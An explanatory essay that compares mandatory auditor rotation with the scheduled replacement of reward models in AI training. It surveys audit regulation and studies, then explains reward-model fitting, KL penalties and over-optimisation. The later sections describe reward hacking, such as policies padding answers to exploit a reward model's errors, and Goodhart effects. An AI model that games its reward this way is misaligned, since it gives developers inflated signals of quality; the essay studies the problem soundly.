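# Where the comparison between rotating auditors and replacing reward models breaks down

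## Auditor rotation, reward models and the argument that links them

Mandatory rotation is a rule that requires a company to change its auditor after a fixed number of years. Regulators impose it because they believe that a long relationship with a client weakens an auditor's judgement. A reward model is a machine-learning model that AI developers train on people's comparisons between outputs to predict which output people would prefer. The developers then use its scores to train another model. Auditors and reward models both evaluate another party's work, and both can become less reliable the longer they do it. This similarity suggests that developers should replace reward models on a schedule, as companies replace auditors, but whether they should depends on why each evaluator becomes less reliable.

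### What an external auditor does, and who chooses one

An external auditor is an accountant from outside a company who examines the financial statements its managers prepared and gives an opinion on whether they present the business fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves, but it is useful to them only if the auditor would be willing to give an unfavourable one. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) therefore requires auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance".

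Awkwardly, the company being audited pays the auditor and has a large say in who gets the work. Under the European Union's Regulation 537/2014, a company that wants a new auditor holds a tender. Its audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts, puts forward at least two candidates and gives reasons for preferring one. The shareholders then choose at a meeting.

A shareholder vote does not always keep managers out of the decision. Hong Kong's stock exchange tightened its rules in April 2026 because some boards had avoided the vote by pressing an auditor to resign near the year-end deadline and then filling the vacancy with a more compliant firm. According to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong exchange tightens rules to avoid auditor shopping* (2026), the city's securities regulator found that auditors at 89 companies had resigned within four months of the deadline for annual results,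 66 of them citing disagreements over fees. Some of those disagreements may have been genuine, and the count does not show how many auditors left under pressure.

### The familiarity threat and the rotation rules

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that professional bodies in many countries adopt. ACCA, one of these bodies, reproduces the 2025 edition for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The Code lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The familiarity threat is the risk that, because of a long or close relationship with a client, an accountant will be "too sympathetic to their interests or too accepting of their work". Long contact with the client's senior managers, its operations or its financial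 statements can create this threat. The Code classes an auditor's worry about losing a longstanding client as a self-interest threat.

Partner rotation replaces the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit, while the firm keeps the client, the files, the rest of the staff and the fee. Firm rotation ends the firm's engagement. Juniors and managers do much of the work (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*), so after partner rotation the new partner may inherit a team that has known the client for years.

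The IESBA Code requires only partner rotation, and it fixes the number of years only for audits of public interest entities, which include listed companies. The count is cumulative, so a partner who leads an audit for four years and then takes three years off has three years left, not seven. During the time away, called the cooling-off period, the former partner may not advise the client or the audit team on technical questions that affect the audit, except to discuss the final year's work with the team. For other clients, the firm assesses the threat from long service case by case. It can take the long-serving person off the team, or keep that person and have an outside reviewer check the work.

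In the United States, section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work, to rotate at least once every five years, as Lennox reports. Rules adopted under the Act by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2003) bar certain partners from serving a client for more than five or seven consecutive years, depending on their role in the audit. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that partners with the five-year limit must then stay away for five years, and those with the seven-year limit for two. It also notes that Congress settled for rotating partners rather than firms after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. The Act did order a study of firm rotation, and in 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that firm rotation might not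 be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost of changing firms and the loss of the old firm's knowledge of the client.

European law limits how long a firm, as well as a partner, may audit the same company. A firm may audit a public interest entity for up to ten years, and for the next four years neither that firm nor any member of its network within the Union may audit the company. Member states may shorten the ten-year limit. They may also extend it to as much as 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it then employs two or more firms jointly. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, if a firm returns in less than four years, its earlier years still count toward the limit. Senior staff must also rotate one person at a time, which keeps some knowledge of the client in the team.

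| Rules | Who must leave | Longest service | Time away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IESBA Code | Engagement partner | 7 years | 5 years | ACCA |
| IESBA Code | Engagement quality reviewer | 7 years | 3 years | ACCA |
| IESBA Code | Other key audit partners | 7 years | 2 years | ACCA |
| United States | Lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years | Treasury & Risk |
| United States | Other team members under the rule | 7 years | 2 years | Treasury & Risk |
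| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years | European Union |
| European Union | Audit firm | 10 years (20 or 24 where a state allows it) | 4 years | European Union |

Several countries have adopted firm rotation and then dropped it. Austria introduced it in 2001 and abandoned it in 2004. Spain set a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995, before it had forced any company to change audit firms. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks in 2008, saying that changing auditors would cost too much during the financial crisis. Lennox finds this reason strange, since most audit failures come to light when companies fail. He takes the reversals as a sign that policy makers were unsure whether rotation was desirable. The reversals are weak evidence that rotation does not work, because the stated reasons mostly concerned cost and competition.

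### How a reward model is fitted and used

A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the right answer, but no program can determine whether a summary is clear or advice is useful. Lambert starts from this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book on the method, noting that nobody has a universally good reward function for chatbots. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but they cannot read every output of a long training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and fit a reward model to stand in for the people who made them.

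Each comparison consists of a prompt, two outputs A and B, and a rater's choice between them. The reward model turns each output into a single number, its score, which we can write r(A) and r(B). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, converts the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

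Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. A reward score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

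Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices the raters made. If raters chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit puts A's score about one point above B's. The reward model computes its scores from the text of the prompt and the output, so it can also score outputs that no rater has seen. Developers need this for training, but it also means that nobody may notice when a score is wrong.

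The policy is the AI model that developers train to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In each round of training, the policy produces a new output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the basic method, the reward model's parameters stay the same throughout.

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the policy they started with, because the reward model's scores are most trustworthy on outputs like those that the raters compared. Training then maximises the following quantity, averaged over the policy's outputs y:

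r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy produces y, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy produces y, and the developer chooses β to set the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. If the current policy gives an answer 8% of the time and the starting policy gave it 2% of the time, the logarithm for that answer is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.14.

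By a standard result, the policy that maximises this quantity multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two outputs start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, this policy produces the higher-scoring output 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. Real training runs only approach this limit, but the multiplier is the same whether the extra point reflects better work or a mistake in the reward model, so scores can rise in training without any gain in quality.

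### The argument from auditors to reward models

With the reward model in the auditor's place and the policy in the client's, the case for scheduled replacement runs as follows:

1. Auditors become less reliable the longer they serve a client.
2. The cause is the relationship between auditor and client.
3. A successor lacks that relationship, so replacing the auditor restores reliability.
4. Reward models become less reliable the longer developers train a policy against them.
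5. Developers should therefore replace reward models on a schedule.

The claims about auditors are less secure than one might infer from the number of rotation laws. Lennox finds little persuasive evidence that mandatory rotation either helps or harms. A successor may bring a fresh perspective, but Lennox also notes a drawback that the third step omits, which is that a new auditor knows less about the company and is less able to tell whether its accounting choices are proper. The IESBA Code describes an understanding of the client as fundamental to audit quality.

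The second step fits the Code's description of the threat. An auditor's familiarity with a senior manager becomes less of a problem when that manager leaves the client, even though the auditor stays. The threat comes from a tie between two parties, and a change on either side can weaken it. If that is right, replacing the auditor should work because the new one arrives without the tie.

There is firmer evidence that reward models become less reliable as a policy trains against them. Lambert writes that the reward model's score usually keeps climbing while the quality people care about peaks and then falls. He illustrates this with a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the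 first model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable wherever a learned model supplies the reward, though developers can reduce it.

The argument for rotating auditors is that an auditor's relationship with the client causes the decline, and a successor does not have that relationship. Reward models also get worse with use, but that similarity alone does not justify replacing them on a schedule. The justification would require showing that they decline for the same reason, or at least for a reason that replacement would also remove.

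There is reason to doubt that the two failures have the same cause. An auditor who has grown too close to a client may accept accounts in the tenth year that the same person would have questioned in the first. A reward model with fixed parameters gives the same output the same score throughout a training run, while the policy's outputs change. The auditor's failure is evaluator capture, in which the evaluator's judgement shifts in favour of the evaluated party because of a relationship, an incentive or that party's influence. In evaluator overfitting, the evaluator stays the same and the evaluated party's outputs shift towards those it scores too high. When this happens in training, Lambert calls it over-optimisation, and he reserves "overfitting" for a model that memorises its training examples.

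Developers might still have good reason to replace a reward model that a policy has overfitted, but the reason would have to be that the new model does not make the same mistakes. It would not be enough that the policy has never been trained against the new model. A second reward model fitted to the same comparisons may well make many of the same mistakes.

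## Evaluator capture and what rotation does about it

### What counts as capture

An evaluator is captured when a relationship, incentive or influence leads it to a different judgement than it would otherwise have reached on the same work. For example, an auditor is captured if she lets a company book a doubtful sale as revenue because she has worked with its finance director for eight years, when she would have objected to the same entry from a company she didn't know.

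An auditor who grows careless with all her clients is unreliable but not captured, because her carelessness doesn't come from her relationship with any one of them. She also isn't captured if she misses a false entry because the client has worked out which accounts she never checks, since she would have missed the same entry in her first year with that client.

The definition allows capture to develop quickly. A fee can sway an auditor from the first day of an engagement, while a friendship takes time to form. This matters because the case for rotation assumes that auditors get worse with years of service, and not all of the usual explanations of capture predict this.

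### Future fees

A new client is expensive to audit at first because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Later audits cost less, but the fee need not fall by as much, because any rival would have to learn the same things and the company would have to pay to switch. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo called the surplus that an incumbent auditor can earn this way a client-specific quasi-rent. An auditor who could lose this surplus has a reason to be lenient with the client. Supporters of firm rotation expect a limit on the length of the engagement to make the auditor less dependent on the client and more willing to stand up to it (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*).

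As a hypothetical example, if the surplus is $100,000 a year and we ignore interest, an auditor who expects to keep the client for another 20 years risks $2 million by giving an unwelcome opinion. Under a nine-year limit, an auditor at the end of the first year risks eight years' surplus, or $800,000. At the end of the eighth year the auditor risks $100,000, and in the ninth there is no later fee to lose. The limit reduces the incentive, but a successor starts with more to lose than the departing auditor had at the end. If fees were the whole problem, auditors under such a limit would become more independent the longer they served.

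Italy has such a limit. Its auditors serve three-year terms, which clients can renew twice. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014), a study of this system, starts from the observation that auditors must win renewal at the end of the first and second terms. According to Bocconi University's *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, audit quality was best in the last term. The result fits the fee explanation, though an auditor in the last term has also known the client for at least six years and expects another firm to see its work soon.

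Partner rotation does much less to weaken the incentive that fees create, because it helps only to the extent that the departing partner's own pay or standing depended on that client.

### Judgement that bends without the auditor noticing

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) doubted that most compromised auditors act deliberately, arguing that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has affected them. People examine evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion that suits them, and accounting leaves plenty of room for this because many entries are estimates. If a struggling customer owes a company $10 million, there may be reasonable arguments for expecting to recover either $6 million or $9 million. An auditor who would rather agree with the client can sincerely find the higher figure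 more convincing.

This bias could well get worse with time. An auditor who accepted a generous estimate last year has to question her own judgement to reject a similar one this year, but a successor has no earlier approval to defend. Florio notes the argument that a partner from a new firm is freer to object to past decisions than a partner from the old one, who would be contradicting a colleague. But the new firm also depends on the client for its fee, so the same conflict of interest begins to affect its judgement.

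### Favours between people who expect to meet again

An evaluator may also favour someone in the hope of a favour in return. This is hard to measure in the field because both parties have reason to hide it. Abbink (1999) therefore built a laboratory bribery game for *Staff Rotation*, after the German government had ordered regular rotation of staff in sensitive posts. The paper was published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

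One player acts as a firm and the other as a public official, though the instructions never mention bribery. The firm may offer the official between one and nine talers, the currency of the experiment, and pays a further two talers to make the offer. If the official accepts, she receives three times the offer, and there is a 0.3% chance that both players lose all their earnings and drop out. She then makes either an honest decision, which pays each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which pays the firm 56 and the official 30 but costs each of the 16 other people in the session three.

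If a firm offers six talers and the official accepts and decides corruptly, each ends up with 48 talers (30 plus 18 for the official, 56 minus 8 for the firm), compared with 36 each without the bribe. But once the official has the money, she would get 54 by deciding honestly. The firm can respond by no longer paying her if they meet in every round, but it can't do anything if it will never knowingly meet her again.

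Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs, who stayed together for 30 rounds, with 54 players who each had a random, anonymous partner every round.

| Result | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra amount firms offered after a corrupt decision, compared with an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
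| Average payoff per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Changing which firms and officials were paired cut the average bribe offer by 44% and the frequency of corrupt decisions by two-thirds. Officials made corrupt decisions less often even when a firm had offered them a bribe, so the smaller offers do not explain the whole fall. Firms still offered bribes in about a third of the rounds.

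This is unusually clean evidence that ending a relationship can reduce capture. The official needs no knowledge of the firm to do her job, so rotation changes only whether she expects to deal with the same person again. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether less capture would make up for having a less knowledgeable evaluator. It also rotated officials every round rather than every five or ten years. Abbink took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment he ran with two colleagues, so he did not randomly assign players to fixed or rotating pairs, although the software was the same and the instructions were nearly identical.

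Later experiments support the effect on officials more consistently than the effect on offers. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated less often when they faced strangers. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* reports another 2020 experiment, in which officials had committed themselves to rewarding bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

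### Sympathy, knowledge and routine

Unlike Abbink's officials, auditors learn things about a client that make them better at their work. They may also settle into a routine, running the same tests in the same places each year. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, notes that repetition can leave new irregularities undetected and let managers predict what the auditor will do. Sympathy for the client can also grow with tenure, and it is the only one of the three that is a form of capture.

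DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in a client's accounts and reports it. Write d for the probability of discovering a serious misstatement and r for the probability of reporting one after discovering it:

quality = d × r

Knowledge raises d and routine lowers it, while sympathy lowers r. Suppose a new auditor discovers 50% of serious misstatements (d = 0.50) and reports 90% of those (r = 0.90), so quality is 0.50 × 0.90, or 0.45. After eight years she discovers 75% but reports only 60%, and quality is still 0.45. A researcher who sees only the product would conclude that tenure makes no difference, although she now conceals two of every five problems she finds. Replacing her with another new auditor would leave quality at 0.45, because the gain in independence would cancel the loss of knowledge.

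Sympathy can lower d as well as r, because an auditor who would rather not find a problem may not look very hard for it.

*Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) reports that US partners interviewed for a 2012 study by Daugherty and colleagues believed they needed up to three years to fully understand a new client. Under a five-year limit, a partner who needed all three years would fully understand the client for only the last two.

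### Why field studies have trouble separating them

Outsiders rarely learn what an auditor found or let pass, so researchers tend to judge an audit by the audited accounts. They often look at accruals, the part of reported profit that does not match cash received or paid in the same year. For example, a sale recorded in December but paid for in March is an accrual in the December accounts. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be and treat a large unexplained remainder as a sign of error or manipulation. However, the remainder may instead reflect an unusual year for the business, and it does not show whether the auditor missed a problem or chose to accept it.

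Auditors and clients also choose one another. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, point out that auditors tend to drop clients that report aggressively, and that these companies tend to go through more auditors, sometimes in search of a more favourable opinion. Lasting relationships are therefore mainly with cautious companies, whose accounts would look better even if no auditor improved with experience.

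Many studies meant to assess firm rotation do not observe a rotation rule. Of the 80 studies Florio found that dealt with firm rotation alone, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Researchers in those countries often compared long engagements with short ones to infer what a rule would do. But a company may have a new auditor because it dismissed the last one over a disagreement, and that kind of change is poor evidence of what happens when the law forces every company to switch.

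Companies did not have to disclose their audit partners' names until 2017, so American researchers could not tell when partners changed. In 2014, Litt and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that each partner served exactly five years after a company changed audit firms. Gipper and colleagues later obtained confidential data from the US audit regulator and found that 38% of partner changes within a firm were not mandatory, so the assumption must have put some changes in the wrong year.

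### The overall record

Florio's review covers 128 empirical studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. She classed 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. Of the 92 studies mainly about audit quality, she classed 32 as favourable, 29 as unfavourable, 22 as neutral and 9 as mixed.

Supporters of rotation can reasonably object to treating these results as evenly balanced. In Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, where companies have had to change audit firms, Florio found no study of company records that linked the rule to worse audits, and favourable results outnumbered neutral ones. The unfavourable results came more often from countries without the rule, especially the United States, where researchers relied on auditors' length of service. If long relationships are mainly with cautious clients, that method will make rotation look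 worse than it is.

South Korea and Indonesia are difficult cases for this defence. Both countries required companies to change audit firms periodically and later dropped the rule. Studies there found that audit quality fell under the rule and improved after it ended.

A count of studies does not show how large the effects were, and it gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Reviewers can also read the same work differently. Florio describes 2015 research by Cameran and colleagues in Italy as showing improvement among clients of smaller audit firms. Federsel summarizes their 2015 work as finding that quality was lower in the first years after a change of firm, while the auditors' hours rose. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* cites research by Cameran and three colleagues as finding that rotation raised fees and did not seem to improve quality.

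Only 12 of the 128 studies dealt mainly with auditor independence, and Florio considers their results positive overall. This is roughly what we would expect if rotation made auditors more willing to report problems but less able to find them. Twelve studies are limited evidence for this, however, and some measured how independent an auditor appeared to investors or bank directors.

### What changes when the partner changes

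Australian audit reports have named the responsible partner since the 1970s, which makes partner changes easier to study there. Biswas and colleagues examined 25,756 sets of annual accounts from 3,192 listed companies between 2004 and 2023, when a partner could serve at most five years. They measured quality by the size of accruals. After the 1,573 mandatory partner changes, quality did not differ significantly from its level in the old partner's final year, and it showed no trend over the new partner's term.

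A supporter of rotation could take this to mean that the limit works because partners leave before familiarity does any damage. A critic could answer that companies are paying for changes that bring no measurable benefit. The data cannot show who is right because no partner in the sample was supposed to serve for more than five years. Accruals are also an imprecise measure in this sample, in which 69% of the accounts show a loss.

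Older Australian evidence does support concern about very long service. Carey and Simnett's 2006 study of accounts from before the limit found lower audit quality when a partner had served for more than seven years. Biswas and colleagues point out that the decline occurred only at audit firms outside the largest six. Larger firms may have had better internal checks or different clients.

Some of the best evidence that changing partners helps comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had access to finance ministry records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts, which reveal more about the audit itself than accruals do. Auditors made more corrections in a new partner's first year and in the old partner's last year, when a successor was about to see the work. But in Taiwan, where partner rotation became mandatory in 2004, Chi and colleagues found that companies that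 had to change partners that year had audits no better than those of other companies, and worse than their own a year earlier.

Italy requires companies to change both their audit partners and their audit firms periodically. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, judged audits there by the quality of reported earnings and the stock market's response to them. Partner rotation appeared to improve both, and firm rotation added no benefit.

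Limiting the terms of both firms and partners can create a problem. An Italian firm must leave after nine years and a partner after seven, so if one partner serves the full seven, a successor from the same firm has only two. *Short Horizon for audit partner and audit quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2024) found lower audit quality among clients of partners with less time ahead of them than among clients of partners with more. It attributes this to the partners with less time having less reason to invest in learning about the client.

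A partner who can serve for only two years has little time to become sympathetic to the client. If sympathy were the main threat, the short-term partners should have done better. The result gives critics good evidence that a loss of knowledge or effort can outweigh any gain in independence. But it does not show whether these partners worked less or knew less. It also does not show how the audits would have compared with audits under no rotation rule, because both limits applied throughout the setting.

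Effort can also fall before a partner leaves. Winn's *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* reports an experiment in which experienced auditors reduced their effort in the year before a mandatory rotation, though less so when the risk of inspection by the US audit regulator was high. This is the opposite of the final-year pattern in China. How a departing partner behaves seems to depend on who is likely to check the work.

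### What changes when the firm changes

Partner rotation may have little effect because so much of the audit remains the same. Some of the largest US firms have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one before taking over. This helps preserve knowledge of the client, but it also gives the new partner time to absorb the old partner's habits.

In Federsel's study of Europe, more new issues appeared in audit reports after a change of firm than after a change of partner. European auditors of public interest entities must describe the most significant issues in each audit, known as key audit matters. Federsel compared these lists from one year to the next, using 6,103 annual observations of 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. On average, 19% of the matters were new when neither the partner nor the firm changed, 22% when the partner changed and 37% when the firm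 changed. After he allowed for other differences between companies, a new firm raised the share by 18 percentage points and a new partner raised it by three. The results were similar for mandatory and voluntary changes.

A new firm therefore draws attention to different parts of the accounts, and supporters of firm rotation can fairly call this a fresh look. Federsel's measure does not show whether the new focus is better, and some of the change may reflect each firm's usual way of describing risks. The finding is also much more relevant to auditors' routines than to their sympathy for managers, since an auditor can choose the right issue to examine and still accept a bad answer from a friendly manager.

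In the Australian data on 2,668 changes of audit firm, Biswas and colleagues found that accruals quality was lower in the new firm's first year than in the next four. This gap was wider for smaller audit firms, smaller clients and less experienced partners. From the second year on, quality was also higher than in the old firm's last year. This suggests that a new firm has to learn about the client before the benefits of the change appear.

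But Australia does not require companies to change audit firms. Some of these companies may have changed because something had gone wrong with the previous audit or the business, in which case the accounts might have improved anyway. The results are weak evidence of what would happen under a rule that also forced out auditors who were doing well.

### Rotation and the auditor's state of mind

Bowlin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning rotation themselves. *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (2015) describes their experiment, in which anonymous pairs played over a computer network, one as manager and the other as auditor. The instructions used neutral terms, and Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism* reports that the participants were students who did not know they were playing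 auditors.

The manager chose between aggressive and conservative reporting, and could make true or false claims to the auditor. The auditor then chose a cheap or a costly audit. A cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if the reporting was aggressive. Aggressive reporting paid off for the manager only when the auditor chose the cheap audit. Bowlin and colleagues could therefore count how often auditors believed lies and how often they chose a cheap audit when they needed a costly one, neither of which researchers can observe directly in company records.

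The effect of rotation depended on the question auditors had in mind. When they assessed how likely a manager's claims were to be true, those in long relationships became too trusting, and rotation reduced this tendency. When they assessed how likely the claims were to be false, those in long relationships did better, and the rotating auditors were too trusting. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes auditors more confident in judging a manager and helps them find support for whichever possibility they are considering. Rotation takes away this confidence, even when it would have helped auditors suspect a manager.

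This is a serious objection to rotation because regulators also want auditors to be sceptical, and rotation did harm in the sceptical condition. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that directing auditors to look for falsehood may be a cheaper remedy. But the participants were students playing an abstract game, with no professional training, colleagues or past audits to draw on, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The journal printed their one-page correction in 2024, which anyone relying on the exact figures should consult.

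### How well the argument stands for auditors

Auditors do not always become less reliable the longer they serve. There is evidence that reliability declines after seven years under the same partner, mainly at smaller audit firms, but Biswas and colleagues found no decline within five years. In the Italian study of three-year terms, auditors did their best work at the end of the term.

The claim that the relationship causes the decline is plausible but incomplete. Abbink's experiment shows that repeated dealings can corrupt an evaluator's decisions even when knowledge and routine play no part. Most field studies cannot show how much of any decline in real audits comes from repeated dealings, and some of it may come from routine. The prospect of future fees also fits the claim poorly, because that incentive is present from the start and can weaken as a fixed term runs out.

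The claim that a successor restores reliability is the weakest of the three. A new auditor is probably more independent, with no old friendship to protect and, if the firm has changed as well, no colleague's decisions to defend. But the client still pays the fee, and the new auditor certainly knows less about the business. Which auditor would do the better audit depends on how long the first has served, how closely the firm checks its own partners and how difficult the client is to understand.

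## Evaluator overfitting without any relationship

Evaluator overfitting is a shift in outputs towards those that an unchanged evaluator scores too high. It requires only an evaluator whose errors vary from one output to the next and a process that favours high scores, so it can happen without any contact between the evaluator and the producer of the outputs.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and an evaluator scores each one. Every score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. We keep the answer with the highest score.

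The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, so the winning score averages about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, or about 1.25.

The evaluator is right on average across all possible answers, but it overrates the winner by 1.25 points. It did not change, and it would have given the winner the same score if there had been no other answers. Nobody wrote any of the answers to deceive it. An answer can score high because it is good or because the evaluator's error favours it, so choosing the highest score tends to select for both.

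The selection was still worth making, because the winner's expected quality is 1.25, compared with zero for a random answer and 1.77 for the answer a perfect evaluator would choose. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the winning score would be about 4.58, with 2.29 points from quality and 2.29 from error. The chosen answer gets better as the pool grows, even though its score overstates its quality by more.

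How the score divides depends on how accurate the evaluator is. For normal distributions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that quality's share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality and error together. For the best of 16 answers, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the error | Expected winning score | Quality | Error |
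|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The least accurate evaluator gives its winner the highest score and picks the worst answer. A developer therefore cannot judge an evaluator by how high its scores rise.

This simple example is closer to real training than it looks. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) liken reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy feedback. They fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller, and this rule fitted their results closely. Under the rule, going from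 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%, but the rule does not explain why quality would fall.

### When more selection makes quality fall

An evaluator that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that an evaluator can be imperfect without lowering quality. Independent, normally distributed errors slow progress without reversing it. Quality falls only if errors outweigh it at the top of the ranking or favour worse outputs.

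A reward model's errors can outweigh quality when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. For example, a reward model might score most answers about right but give an enormous score to a few rare strings of words. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of quality and quality has much lighter tails, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of outputs picked at random as the score needed for selection rises. This happens because nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error, which is unrelated to quality.

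If the errors in the example with 16 answers were heavy-tailed, quality would rise at first and then fall back towards zero as the number of answers grew. It would not go below zero, because the errors do not favour bad answers over good ones.

The title of Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, constructed a harmful case by making the largest errors fall on the worst outputs, so that selection drives quality to its minimum. They found that when quality and error were jointly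 normal, quality kept rising even if the two were correlated, provided quality varied more than error.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores and found that the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They suspect that when quality falls in training, the reward model's errors depend on quality. They could not search every possible output, so rarer text might still produce extreme scores.

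A reward model's errors can come to depend on quality when training produces outputs unlike those the model learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually better. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training against it first improves the answers by lengthening them towards 300 words. It then pads them to 600, which makes them worse while their scores continue to rise. The reward model applied the same rule throughout, but the rule was a good guide only to the answers in its training data.

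### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring such a fall requires knowing the true quality of many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised outputs against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality had changed.

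The researchers optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the policy produces n outputs and only the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, to measure how far the outputs had moved. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for 16 outputs and about 10 for 60,000.

With the average gold score at the start set to zero, these formulas fitted the later scores:

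Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves quality, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n selection the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Putting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

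| Method | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance d at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β × exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n selection reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 outputs per prompt. Halving β would double both the distance and the gain. Best-of-n selection loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own.

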